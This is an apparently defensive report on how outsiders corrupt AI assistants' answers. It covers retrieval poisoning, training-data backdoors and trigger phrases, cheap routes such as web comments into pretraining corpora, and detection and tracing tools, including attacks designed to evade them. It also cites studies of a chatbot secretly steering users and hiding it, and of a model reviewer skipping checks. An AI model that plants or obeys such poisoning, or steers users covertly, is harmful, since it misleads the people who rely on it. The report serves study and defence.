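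A more serious problem is that Llama answered 81% of the Natural Questions set correctly without any documents. When five documents were planted, it would therefore have been more accurate ignoring the store than using any defence in the table. ShieldRAG's accuracy with five planted documents fell from 77% to 68% when Wei and colleagues removed the step that draws on the model's own knowledge. The defence would probably do worse on questions about suppliers, where the model has no such knowledge.

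A low attack success rate can also hide damage that the defence causes. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, put the same questions to systems with and without planted documents, and with and without a defence. They found that existing defences prevent some false answers but introduce others, including cases where the attacker's answer appears only after the defence is switched on. This could happen, for example, if a filter removes the genuine passage and leaves the planted one. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 questions, and a defence prevents 30 of those false answers but introduces 5 new ones. The success rate falls to 15%, but that figure doesn't show that the defence caused 5 of the 15 false answers.

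Dahal and Xiong also separate answers that merely mention the false claim from those that endorse it. An assistant that writes "one document alleges late deliveries, but the logs show none" has answered correctly, yet a simple text search for the claim would count the attack as a success. The way successful attacks are counted can change which defence performs best, so a company comparing products should ask each seller how it counted them.

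### Tracing a false answer to its passage

When somebody notices a false answer, the company needs to find the passage behind it. If the system saved the passages given to the model, an investigator can remove them one at a time, as in the ranking tests, until the false claim disappears from the answer. If the claim remains each time, two passages may both contain it, so she should also try removing them in groups. She can then use the passage's provenance to find the original file and how it arrived.

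Researchers have automated parts of this work. RAGForensics, one of the tracing methods in Xu and colleagues' survey, uses a language model to check the retrieved passages for text that supports an answer a user already suspects. TRACE, the method Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, works without a suspected answer. It calculates how strongly each word in the retrieved passages influences the model's output. It then picks out influential words that recur in several passages, checks them a second time, and raises an alarm if the pattern persists.

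TRACE flags a set of passages and often reveals the planted answer, but it doesn't show which passage the answer came from, so an investigator has to search the set for the words it reports. At its most sensitive setting, it identified at least part of the planted answer in about 90% of cases on two sets of questions and in over 70% on a third. At a more balanced setting, it detected 88% of poisoned sets of passages, identified the answer in 81%, and wrongly flagged 13% of clean sets.

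That false-alarm rate is a problem if poisoning is rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 questions retrieve a poisoned set. TRACE would catch about 88 of these sets and raise roughly 13,100 false alarms, or about 150 for each poisoned set it caught. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it only for initial screening. TRACE is also more likely to raise a false alarm when genuine passages agree. On 17 sets in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%.

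The method has two further limits for a case like C's overview. It looks for words that recur across passages, and Chen and colleagues tested it with five planted documents per question, so they have not validated it for a single false document. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company has if it runs an open model itself but not if it rents one through an ordinary interface.

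*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) reports that older methods for finding false text, which work on whole passages, mark too much when the aim is to find the exact false words. Its own method traces an answer to individual characters. This matters when the false sentence is in a document that the company needs to keep, such as a 40-page data sheet.

The clean-up has to cover the index as well as the original file. Tran and colleagues describe a demonstration where Microsoft's Copilot exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document. After removing C's overview, the company should search the store for other copies of the claim, including summaries that staff wrote from the assistant's earlier answers, and then ask the assistant about A again.

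## Corrupted training data

Deleting C's overview from the knowledge base doesn't help if a model has already trained on it. The assistant could then repeat the false claim about A's deliveries even when it retrieves nothing.

Training-data poisoning changes the model itself. It can create a backdoor that only a particular trigger activates. A model with a backdoor might recommend C whenever a question contains a certain phrase, and compare the suppliers normally otherwise. Poisoning can also shift the model's beliefs or preferences generally, without a trigger. The model would then lean towards C in every comparison, however the manager worded her question.

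A supplier would probably prefer the general shift, because it doesn't control what the manager types. The best-known results, however, concern backdoors.

### Which stages an outsider can reach

Pretraining is the first phase of training and uses text from the public web. Before it begins, developers use software to extract the text from each page and filter out pages that are too short, repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset. Developers use one form of it, instruction tuning, to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Companies also fine-tune finished models to adapt them to their own work.

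Outsiders can get text into pretraining data by publishing it on the web. They can't change the filters that developers apply to this data, but they may know how the filters work, because some developers publish them. They normally have no access to a developer's fine-tuning data. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence is more exposed, because outsiders wrote some of that correspondence.

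In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning pretraining data was practical. One of their methods was to buy expired web addresses that published datasets still pointed to. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M, at about $60. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That text would have made up about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training corpus.

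In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned data survive the later stages of training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the largest models still produced gibberish when given a trigger phrase, revealed their prompts and favoured false claims, such as that California is larger than Texas. A backdoor meant to switch off the models' safety limits mostly did not survive.

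### Why 250 documents were enough

Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is a huge amount of text, so Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to corrupt a fixed share of it.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each standard run used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, which brought the total to 24 configurations, and ran each configuration three times.

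The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the backdoor did not work reliably at any size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so we can compare poisoning a constant share of the training data with poisoning a constant number of documents. The last row uses the NIST taxonomy's example of a very large model, but nobody has tested the result at that size.

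| Model | Training text | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 520 billion parameters (untested) | 11 trillion tokens | about 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

Training on more data does not protect a model if attackers need only a fixed number of documents to corrupt it, and a larger crawl of the web also gives them more places to publish. More data would protect large models if attackers instead needed a fixed share of it, because few outsiders could place millions of documents.

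The finding may help attackers less than it seems to. Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting a particular page into the training data, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer.

### Gibberish and business advice

Publishing 250 articles may not be enough to make a model recommend supplier C. Almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, whereas a useful recommendation has to name the right company in the right context and sound sensible. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

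An invented trigger also appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the poisoned documents are the model's only evidence of what should follow it. A false claim about a company has to outweigh whatever else is written about that company online, which may be a great deal for a large company and almost nothing for a small one.

The researchers also measured the gibberish before instruction tuning. In separate tests, they planted a backdoor that made models switch from English to German, then fine-tuned the models to answer in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for a model called Pythia it fell almost to zero. But these examples corrected the exact behaviour that the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't write such examples on purpose.

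### From a web comment to the training data

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how likely an outsider's text is to get there. They considered public comments, which let people add text to pages they don't own, and estimated the chance that a comment on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data:

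P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then simulated comments on those pages, without posting anything on live sites. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the general filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, so about 5.5% passed every filter.

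0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its results section gives 0.13%, which matches the product.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of documents in Dolma 3, a recent training corpus. But 0.13% is the chance of success for one page, so an outsider would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that share. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and some sites have defences against automated posting that the scan couldn't detect. The estimate also comes from a single set of filters.

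To get 250 comments into the data at this rate, an attacker would have to try to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. However, their comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain about 3% as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, and nobody has shown that so little text can plant anything in a model.

Attackers could not use advertisements to corrupt the training data. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the raw pages, because the advertising content loads only when a browser opens the page.

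Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. In the researchers' test of this step, only 1.2% of the gibberish survived, compared with 65.3% of plain claims that one thing is better than another. Rewriting therefore removes many crude backdoors but leaves most ordinary-looking propaganda in place.

### What instruction tuning leaves behind

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments change a model's preferences. They trained models on short texts that favoured one company in each of three pairs of competitors (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the rise in this rate, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

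| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before instruction tuning | After | 0.001% poison, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Instruction tuning with clean data reduced a preference shift in the largest model from 19.0 points to 2.6. With a hundredth as much poisoned data, the shift after tuning was 2.3 points, so these small effects may be partly chance. Poisoned texts are harder to filter out when they have no labels marking them as questions and answers. With such unlabelled texts, the 1.3-billion-parameter model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one.

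Before instruction tuning, the lower dose had a greater effect on larger models. Larger models trained on more data, so they saw more poisoned text at the same percentage. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned texts matters more than their share of the training data.

A shift of 2.6 points would change about one close comparison in 40. The purchasing manager would not notice it, but C might profit from it if thousands of buyers used the same model.

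### Does size protect a model?

Graf and colleagues found that the larger models they tested kept less of the planted preference after instruction tuning, but another study found the opposite trend. The largest model Graf and colleagues tested has 1.3 billion parameters, so their finding may not extend to leading commercial models. If it did, planting a preference in one of those models this way would be almost pointless.

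In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to make them run an attacker's command in response to a trigger. The researchers then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was ordinary text, the models ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts, in order of model size. When it was a rare string, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

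These figures are higher than they would be for a single try. A rate of 92.7% within 32 tries is possible even if each try succeeds only about 8% of the time. A much smaller set of 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, still worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, but the researchers ran that test only once.

The two studies' results may differ because of what each one planted. Instruction tuning includes many examples of balanced, helpful answers, which could overwrite a general preference for Boeing, but it hardly ever includes an attacker's trigger, so it may leave a backdoor intact. Neither study tested this explanation. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed, so a trend measured at one point in training may not hold later.

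It therefore seems unwise to assume that size protects a model from backdoors. For general preferences, the evidence from small models is mildly reassuring, but it shows very little about models hundreds of times larger.

### False facts that a quiz can miss

Alber and colleagues found in a 2025 Nature Medicine study that medical language models are vulnerable to poisoned training data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that the team compared the poisoned models with clean ones and had clinical reviewers assess the harm in the models' text without knowing which model had produced it.

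A model's answer to a direct question is a poor guide to how it uses the same fact elsewhere, so reviewing longer texts matters. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then asked them seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and applied a fixed rule to the answers to pick one of eight cities. This method picked the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time.

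Poisoned models could also do well on direct comparisons but fail in the game. In one experiment, the researchers retrained poisoned models on the true capitals until they got at least 96.4% of direct comparisons right. In the game, these models were right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while clean models with the same extra training scored 88.4%. This result comes from three runs. When the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them, the retrained models scored 82.7%.

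The team also used real misinformation from Facebook posts, which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After models were trained on 100 passages based on the posts, 15 of their 36 answers about the fires contained the assertion that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 answers included the number 183, so a search for it would have missed the other eight.

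Similarly, a model that had learned C's claim about A might correctly deny that A was late eleven times but still describe A as unreliable in a briefing.

### A rented model and a company's own fine-tuning

Most organisations rent a model from a developer and can't see its training data or parameters, or remove anything from the model. The purchasing manager's company can ask the developer where the data came from, how it treats user comments and what changed in the latest version. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip out comments, give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare copies of a page from different dates to find text added by strangers. A customer can ask about these measures but usually can't check the reply.

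An outsider needs much less material to affect the company's own fine-tuning, although the company has much more control over it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a language-switching backdoor work more than 80% of the time.

One customer could send 90 support tickets, but in the experiment the attacker wrote both the questions and the answers. Employees write the replies in a ticket archive, so a customer can't directly supply the answers the model learns if the company trains it only to produce those replies. The risk is greater if the company trains on raw text such as supplier brochures, forum posts or scraped reviews, because the model then learns to reproduce text that outsiders wrote.

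A name can also trigger a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up. The strongest version at each of six model sizes did so in 55% to 100% of answers that discussed the person. A supplier's name might also work as a trigger. However, most of the study's models were trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, which would be hard to miss in a company's own data.

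The simplest protection is to use fine-tuning for tone and format and to keep facts about suppliers in the knowledge base, where staff can correct them. If the training set must include outside text, the company can limit how much comes from any one sender and have someone read a sample. Later training on clean data also helps. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples then reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

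### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A test can reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger, or something close to it. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 questions that staff ask. A test with 1,000 typical questions has about a 1% chance of including the trigger, and the model will answer questions without it normally.

Scores on general tests reveal little either. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks. Hughes and colleagues did find shifts of up to 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Such a shift could be a warning, but detecting it required a clean model with the same fine-tuning, which a customer rarely has.

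Searching the training text can also fail to reveal poisoning. According to Souly and colleagues, the 2025 study *Winter Soldier* taught models to respond to specific prompts that never appeared in the training data. The poisoned models also showed no significant difference on standard tests.

Researchers have therefore tried to find triggers by examining the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three clues. A trigger tends to dominate the model's internal processing whatever the rest of the prompt contains, poisoned models often repeat fragments of the poisoned data, and an incomplete trigger may still work. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a rented model. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that praised C in different words each time would be harder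 to find.

Hughes and colleagues compared several methods of searching for the planted trigger on a collection of about 800 backdoored models. The best method tried about 24,000 candidate words to see which changed the model's behaviour most. It ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list beforehand, and a real investigator couldn't be sure the list included it. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger from scratch never found it.

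A method may also come close to the trigger without finding it exactly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a case in which the top suggestions closely resembled the trigger but none activated the backdoor. An investigator who only checked whether the suggestions worked would have cleared the model.

Attackers can adapt to these methods. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used only the parameters of two small models to identify part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had designed the training to evade it.

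### Signs of corrupted training data

The quickest check is for the manager's colleagues to turn off web search, the knowledge base and memory, then ask about A again in a new conversation. If the claim about late deliveries disappears, it probably came from something the assistant retrieved. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training or may be guessing, as language models often do when their training data contains little about a company. A claim about events after the model's training data ends can't have come from training.

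A model with a backdoor can pass this check. If the trigger is in a web page or a supplier's file, turning off retrieval also removes the trigger, so the model behaves normally. The team should therefore also test the model with the saved passages from the suspicious answer, removing them one at a time.

Comparing models from different developers can help reveal corrupted training data. If one model criticises a company and three others do not, there is reason to suspect that model's training. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that their training data is sound, because many developers use the same web data. Two well-known public training sets, FineWeb and DCLM, consist entirely of pages from Common Crawl.

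Small differences between two versions of a model take many questions to detect. Suppose a team asks both versions to choose between A and C, using many different questions in which either could win. If C's share rises by 19 points, the team needs about 55 questions per version to distinguish the change from chance. If it rises by 2.6 points, the team needs about 3,000 per version. Even a clear change doesn't prove poisoning, because the developer may have changed the data, the instruction tuning or the safety rules.

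A company that fine-tunes its own model can get a better comparison than the original model by training a second copy in the same way without the outside text. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements about capital cities, it scored 4.39 points below the original model on a broad knowledge test. But it scored only 0.31 points below a model trained in the same way on true statements, so most of the loss came from the extra training, not the false content.

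To help trace the cause, the company should record where each training example came from and which versions of the model trained on it. If the team finds that most examples mentioning A came from C's e-mail addresses, it can remove them and fine-tune the original model again. This is safer than adding corrections to the poisoned version. In the capital-city experiment, corrections fixed the direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

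## How an organisation can find out that answers were altered

Most of the checks described so far begin when somebody doubts an answer. Suppose the assistant has recommended supplier C for packaging film, the purchasing manager has signed the contract, and nobody doubts the recommendation.

Finding out about a manipulated answer takes three separate abilities: noticing that the answer is wrong or slanted, tracing how the outsider changed it, and identifying who else acted on it. A company can have one without the others. A manager who knows that A delivers on time will notice a false claim about late deliveries, but she can't trace it if nobody saved the passages the model read. An engineer may find C's false overview and delete it without learning that another plant dropped A because of it last month.

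### How often people check an answer

People report checking AI answers far more often than researchers see them open a cited source. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious, but this is little help against a planted claim that looks normal.

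The Pew Research Center tracked 900 US adults for a month and found that they clicked a link inside a Google AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. The 1% figure covers every kind of search, including many where nobody needs to check anything, so it is weak evidence of how often people click those links when choosing a supplier.

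Other studies give higher figures, partly because they count something else. In a search-industry study, 19% of mobile users and 7.4% of desktop users clicked a citation in such a summary (Search Engine Land, *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews*). In what appears to be the same study, users opened a second source to verify the information in 38% of sessions (The Decoder, *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior*). In a British survey, only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*).

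Even people asked to judge the accuracy of AI answers seldom open the references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed answers from nine assistants. They used ChatGPT's references most, but clicked on them only about 12% of the time. The sample is tiny, but these students had more reason to check than most office workers do.

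Counting clicks on citations also misses some of the checking that people do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them, and recorded which pages they opened. Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened were links from the chatbot. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never opened any. Checking depended much more on the person than on the question, so a company can't assume that its staff will check the answers that most need it.

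Many wrong answers go unnoticed when nobody checks them. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), up to 51.3% of participants accepted a false answer without looking at the video it was about, and their confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra work.

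A slanted answer is probably harder to notice than a wrong one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose an e-book with help from a chatbot that had been secretly told to promote a random fifth of the catalogue. Of the people who used the chatbot, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. Only 22.3% noticed any steering, and 14.6% did when the chatbot was also told to hide it. The steering in this experiment came from the chatbot's operator, not an outsider. It may also be easier to notice steering when choosing between bids, because a manager can compare prices and delivery times, while the choice of a book is a matter of taste.

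### Whether warnings or a second reviewer help

The usual remedy is a line under the answer saying that AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on such measures and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. The paper distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A warning can make people more sceptical without changing their decision.

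In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. A label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it but left them about as convinced that they were in the right. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of people who chose a promoted book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

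Specific warnings at the right moment look more promising. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a program that monitors a conversation and warns the user when it detects manipulation. People without the program followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7% for people who received immediate warnings. When people also had to respond to the warning in writing, the rate was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the other two. Each group had only about 30 people.

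Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative turn. The immediate warnings changed what people chose but did not make them noticeably better at reporting manipulation. A company that installs similar warnings may therefore make fewer bad purchases and still receive no reports.

Blanchard and colleagues also found that showing sources tends to reduce people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase it. Telling people where a system tends to fail helped them find errors. A note that a claim's only source is C's own website would probably help the manager more than a permanent banner. Such a note may matter most for comparisons like hers, since *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found preliminary evidence that people are worse at judging when to rely on AI if the answers are complex.

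Checking a chatbot's answers with a second AI system may not expose the wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted another AI source were more accurate overall, while those who opened more web pages were not. But the benefit was significant only on questions where the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, consulting another AI made no clear difference, so the second system may mainly have reassured people about correct answers.

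*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested models as reviewers of AI-written work that contained planted errors. Even the pooled reviews identified only 56.7% of the errors. A reviewer may also choose not to check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs about company accounts and could look up one figure at a time. When the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in about three in four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. It found every planted error whenever it checked, so its failures came from skipping checks. Its instructions penalised checking, and at low error rates skipping was the better choice under those instructions.

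A company can avoid this by requiring the reviewer to check particular facts every time, such as certificates and delivery records. The reviewer also needs a different source from the first model, because if both use the same false overview, the reviewer may well confirm the first model's answer.

### What the customer can see

When another company hosts the assistant, the customer sees only part of what shaped an answer. The division below is typical, but it depends on the product and the contract.

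| Part of the system | Customer can usually see | Only the provider can see, unless it shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question and any attached files | The provider's standing instructions and the full text the model received |
| Sources | The links and the company's own documents | Rewritten search queries, ranking scores, and pages that missed the cut-off |
| Memory | The saved entries | The system's full record of how each entry got there |
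| Model | A product name, sometimes a version | Parameters, training data and unannounced changes |
| Other victims | Its own staff's mail and click records | The same pattern at other customers |

A company that builds its own assistant around a rented model can also save the passages the assistant retrieves and every change to its memory. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for organisations* advises buyers to ask what logging is available for prompts, retrieval sources and tool actions. Buyers can get a good answer much more easily before they sign the contract than during an investigation.

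### Changing one thing at a time

If the manager now suspects the recommendation of C, her colleagues should first save the conversation, the sources and the stored memories, because tests and clean-up can destroy evidence. They should then repeat the unchanged question to get a baseline, as in the ranking tests. After that, they can make one change, repeat the question, and restore the original conditions before making the next change.

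| Change | What it suggests if C loses its lead | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session without memory | A stored note or an earlier message helped C | It also removes honest notes, such as the manager's need for short lead times |
| Web search off | Something on the web helped C | It also removes genuine news, and the model may guess instead |
| Suspect source removed | That source mattered | The source may be accurate, and another passage may take its place |
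| Source order changed | C's lead depended on position | Position bias can occur without any outsider |
| Same material, another model | The first model's training, or its readiness to follow hidden instructions, helped C | Two honest models may weigh price and speed differently |

If C keeps its lead, the result is just as easy to misread. With web search off, C may still come out ahead because of a note the assistant saved from a web page weeks earlier. Another model may give the same answer because it drew on the same false article. The team can avoid the replacement problem in the third row by giving the model four passages, without adding a new fifth one.

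An organisation usually can't remove a single page from a hosted assistant's search results, but it can test a suspect page by turning search off, pasting all the saved sources into a new conversation, and then repeating the test without that page. This is an approximation, because the assistant may have read pages that it didn't cite. The pasted text also arrives in the user's own message, so the assistant may be more likely to follow a hidden instruction in it than it was when it read the same instruction on the web. If the assistant doesn't repeat the suspect answer with all the sources pasted in, the organisation hasn't reproduced the problem and can't draw any conclusion from leaving one out.

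Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The reply may point to a page worth testing, but it is also a generated answer and may not give the actual cause of the first one.

A difference between two sets of runs may be due to chance. Suppose C comes first in 14 of 20 unchanged runs and in 10 of 20 with web search off. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. If C came first in only 4 of the 20 runs with web search off, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. Running more tests makes at least one false result more likely. If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false result, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will be false, so the team should repeat any test that gives a surprising result.

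Routes can also combine. Suppose there is a false article about A on the web and a note in memory that C is the preferred supplier. The team might get these counts for C coming first:

| | Article available | Article removed |
|---|---|---|
| Note in memory | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Note deleted | 13 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Either one is enough to keep C on top, so a team that removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. If removing each thing alone has no effect, removing two together is worth trying.

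If the note instead only tells the assistant to trust the website that carries the article, removing either the note or the article would fix the answer. The team might then stop after finding one of them, leaving the other in place, where it could affect later answers.

### Asking the same questions every week

A company can look for altered answers before anyone becomes suspicious by regularly asking the assistant a fixed set of questions. Some should have answers that staff have already verified, such as A's support number or the expiry date of its food-safety certificate. Others should be open comparisons, for which the team records who comes first, the reasons given and the sites cited.

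One run per question isn't enough. If an altered answer appears in 30% of runs, each run misses it with probability 0.7, and five independent runs all miss it with probability

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or about 17%.

Nine runs would bring this below 5%, and 13 would bring it below 1%.

As in a citation audit, the team should spread the runs over several days. Suppose the search index returns the false page on 30% of days, and every run on such a day gives the altered answer. Five runs on one day would then miss the alteration 70% of the time, the same as a single run. Five runs on five different days would miss it 17% of the time, provided that whether the page appears on one day doesn't affect whether it appears on another.

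The calculation also assumes that the person who reads an altered answer recognises it. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people noticed steering about 22% of the time. If the reader notices altered answers at that rate, each run has a 6.6% chance of exposing the problem, and there is a 71% chance that five runs all miss it. This is a good reason to include questions with verified answers, because software can automatically compare the AI's answers with them.

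Answers can change without anyone having manipulated them. If the team tests 40 questions a week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it should expect two false alarms a week. The significance of a change also depends on how much the assistant's answers normally vary. When Ouyang and Narechania repeated questions in fresh sessions in July 2025, Claude gave exactly ten references every time, while DeepSeek gave a varying number that averaged about two. A sudden change in the number of references would therefore have been a much stronger warning sign for Claude than for DeepSeek.

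The provider may also have updated the model. If many unrelated answers change in the same week, an update is more likely than an attack on answers about packaging film. Test questions can also miss tampering. If the team runs them from a clean account, they can't reveal a note planted in the assistant's memory in one employee's account, and they can't detect altered answers on subjects that nobody thought to include.

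### Why most alerts may be false

Software that scans every document in the knowledge base has the same problem as TRACE, the tracing method described earlier: false documents are rare, so most alerts are wrong. Suppose 10 of 10,000 documents are false, and a detector catches 95% of false documents and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. On average it catches 9.5 false documents and flags 199.8 of the 9,990 honest ones. The share of alerts that are right is

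9.5 / (9.5 + 199.8) ≈ 0.045, or about 4.5%.

Roughly 21 of every 22 alerts are therefore wrong. At ten minutes each, checking them all takes one person about 35 hours, and she may stop taking the alerts seriously long before she finishes.

The company can get better results from the same detector by scanning fewer documents. If it can tell from its records that all ten false documents are among the 500 that came from outside, it can scan only those. The detector then raises about ten false alarms, about half of its alerts are correct, and the work takes just over three hours. A second detector with the same error rates, applied only to the original alerts, would raise the share of correct alerts to 69%, but the two together would catch about nine of the ten false documents. The gain would also be much smaller if both detectors made the same mistakes.

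Some published tools have false-alarm rates above 2%. Chen and colleagues got TRACE's rate for sets of retrieved passages down to 7.7% at a cautious setting. In nearly half of those false alarms, the answer that TRACE reported as planted was the correct one.

### What to record

Logs make it possible to trace an answer and find the people who acted on it. In its guidance on incident response, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that evidence can disappear if an organisation doesn't log prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes. For altered answers, the following records matter most:

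| Record | What the team can find out with it |
|---|---|
| Question, answer, user and time | Who received the answer, and when |
| Retrieved passages, with document and version | What the model read, and which other answers drew on the same passage |
| Citations | What the user could have checked |
| Memory changes | When a note about C appeared, and in which conversation |
| Model version and settings | Whether the provider changed something at the same time |

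The log should be searchable by passage as well as by user. Once the team has traced the false claim to C's overview, it can look up every answer for which the assistant retrieved that overview. The team has to search separately for copies of the claim. For links that plant notes, the mail and click records described earlier show who may have been exposed.

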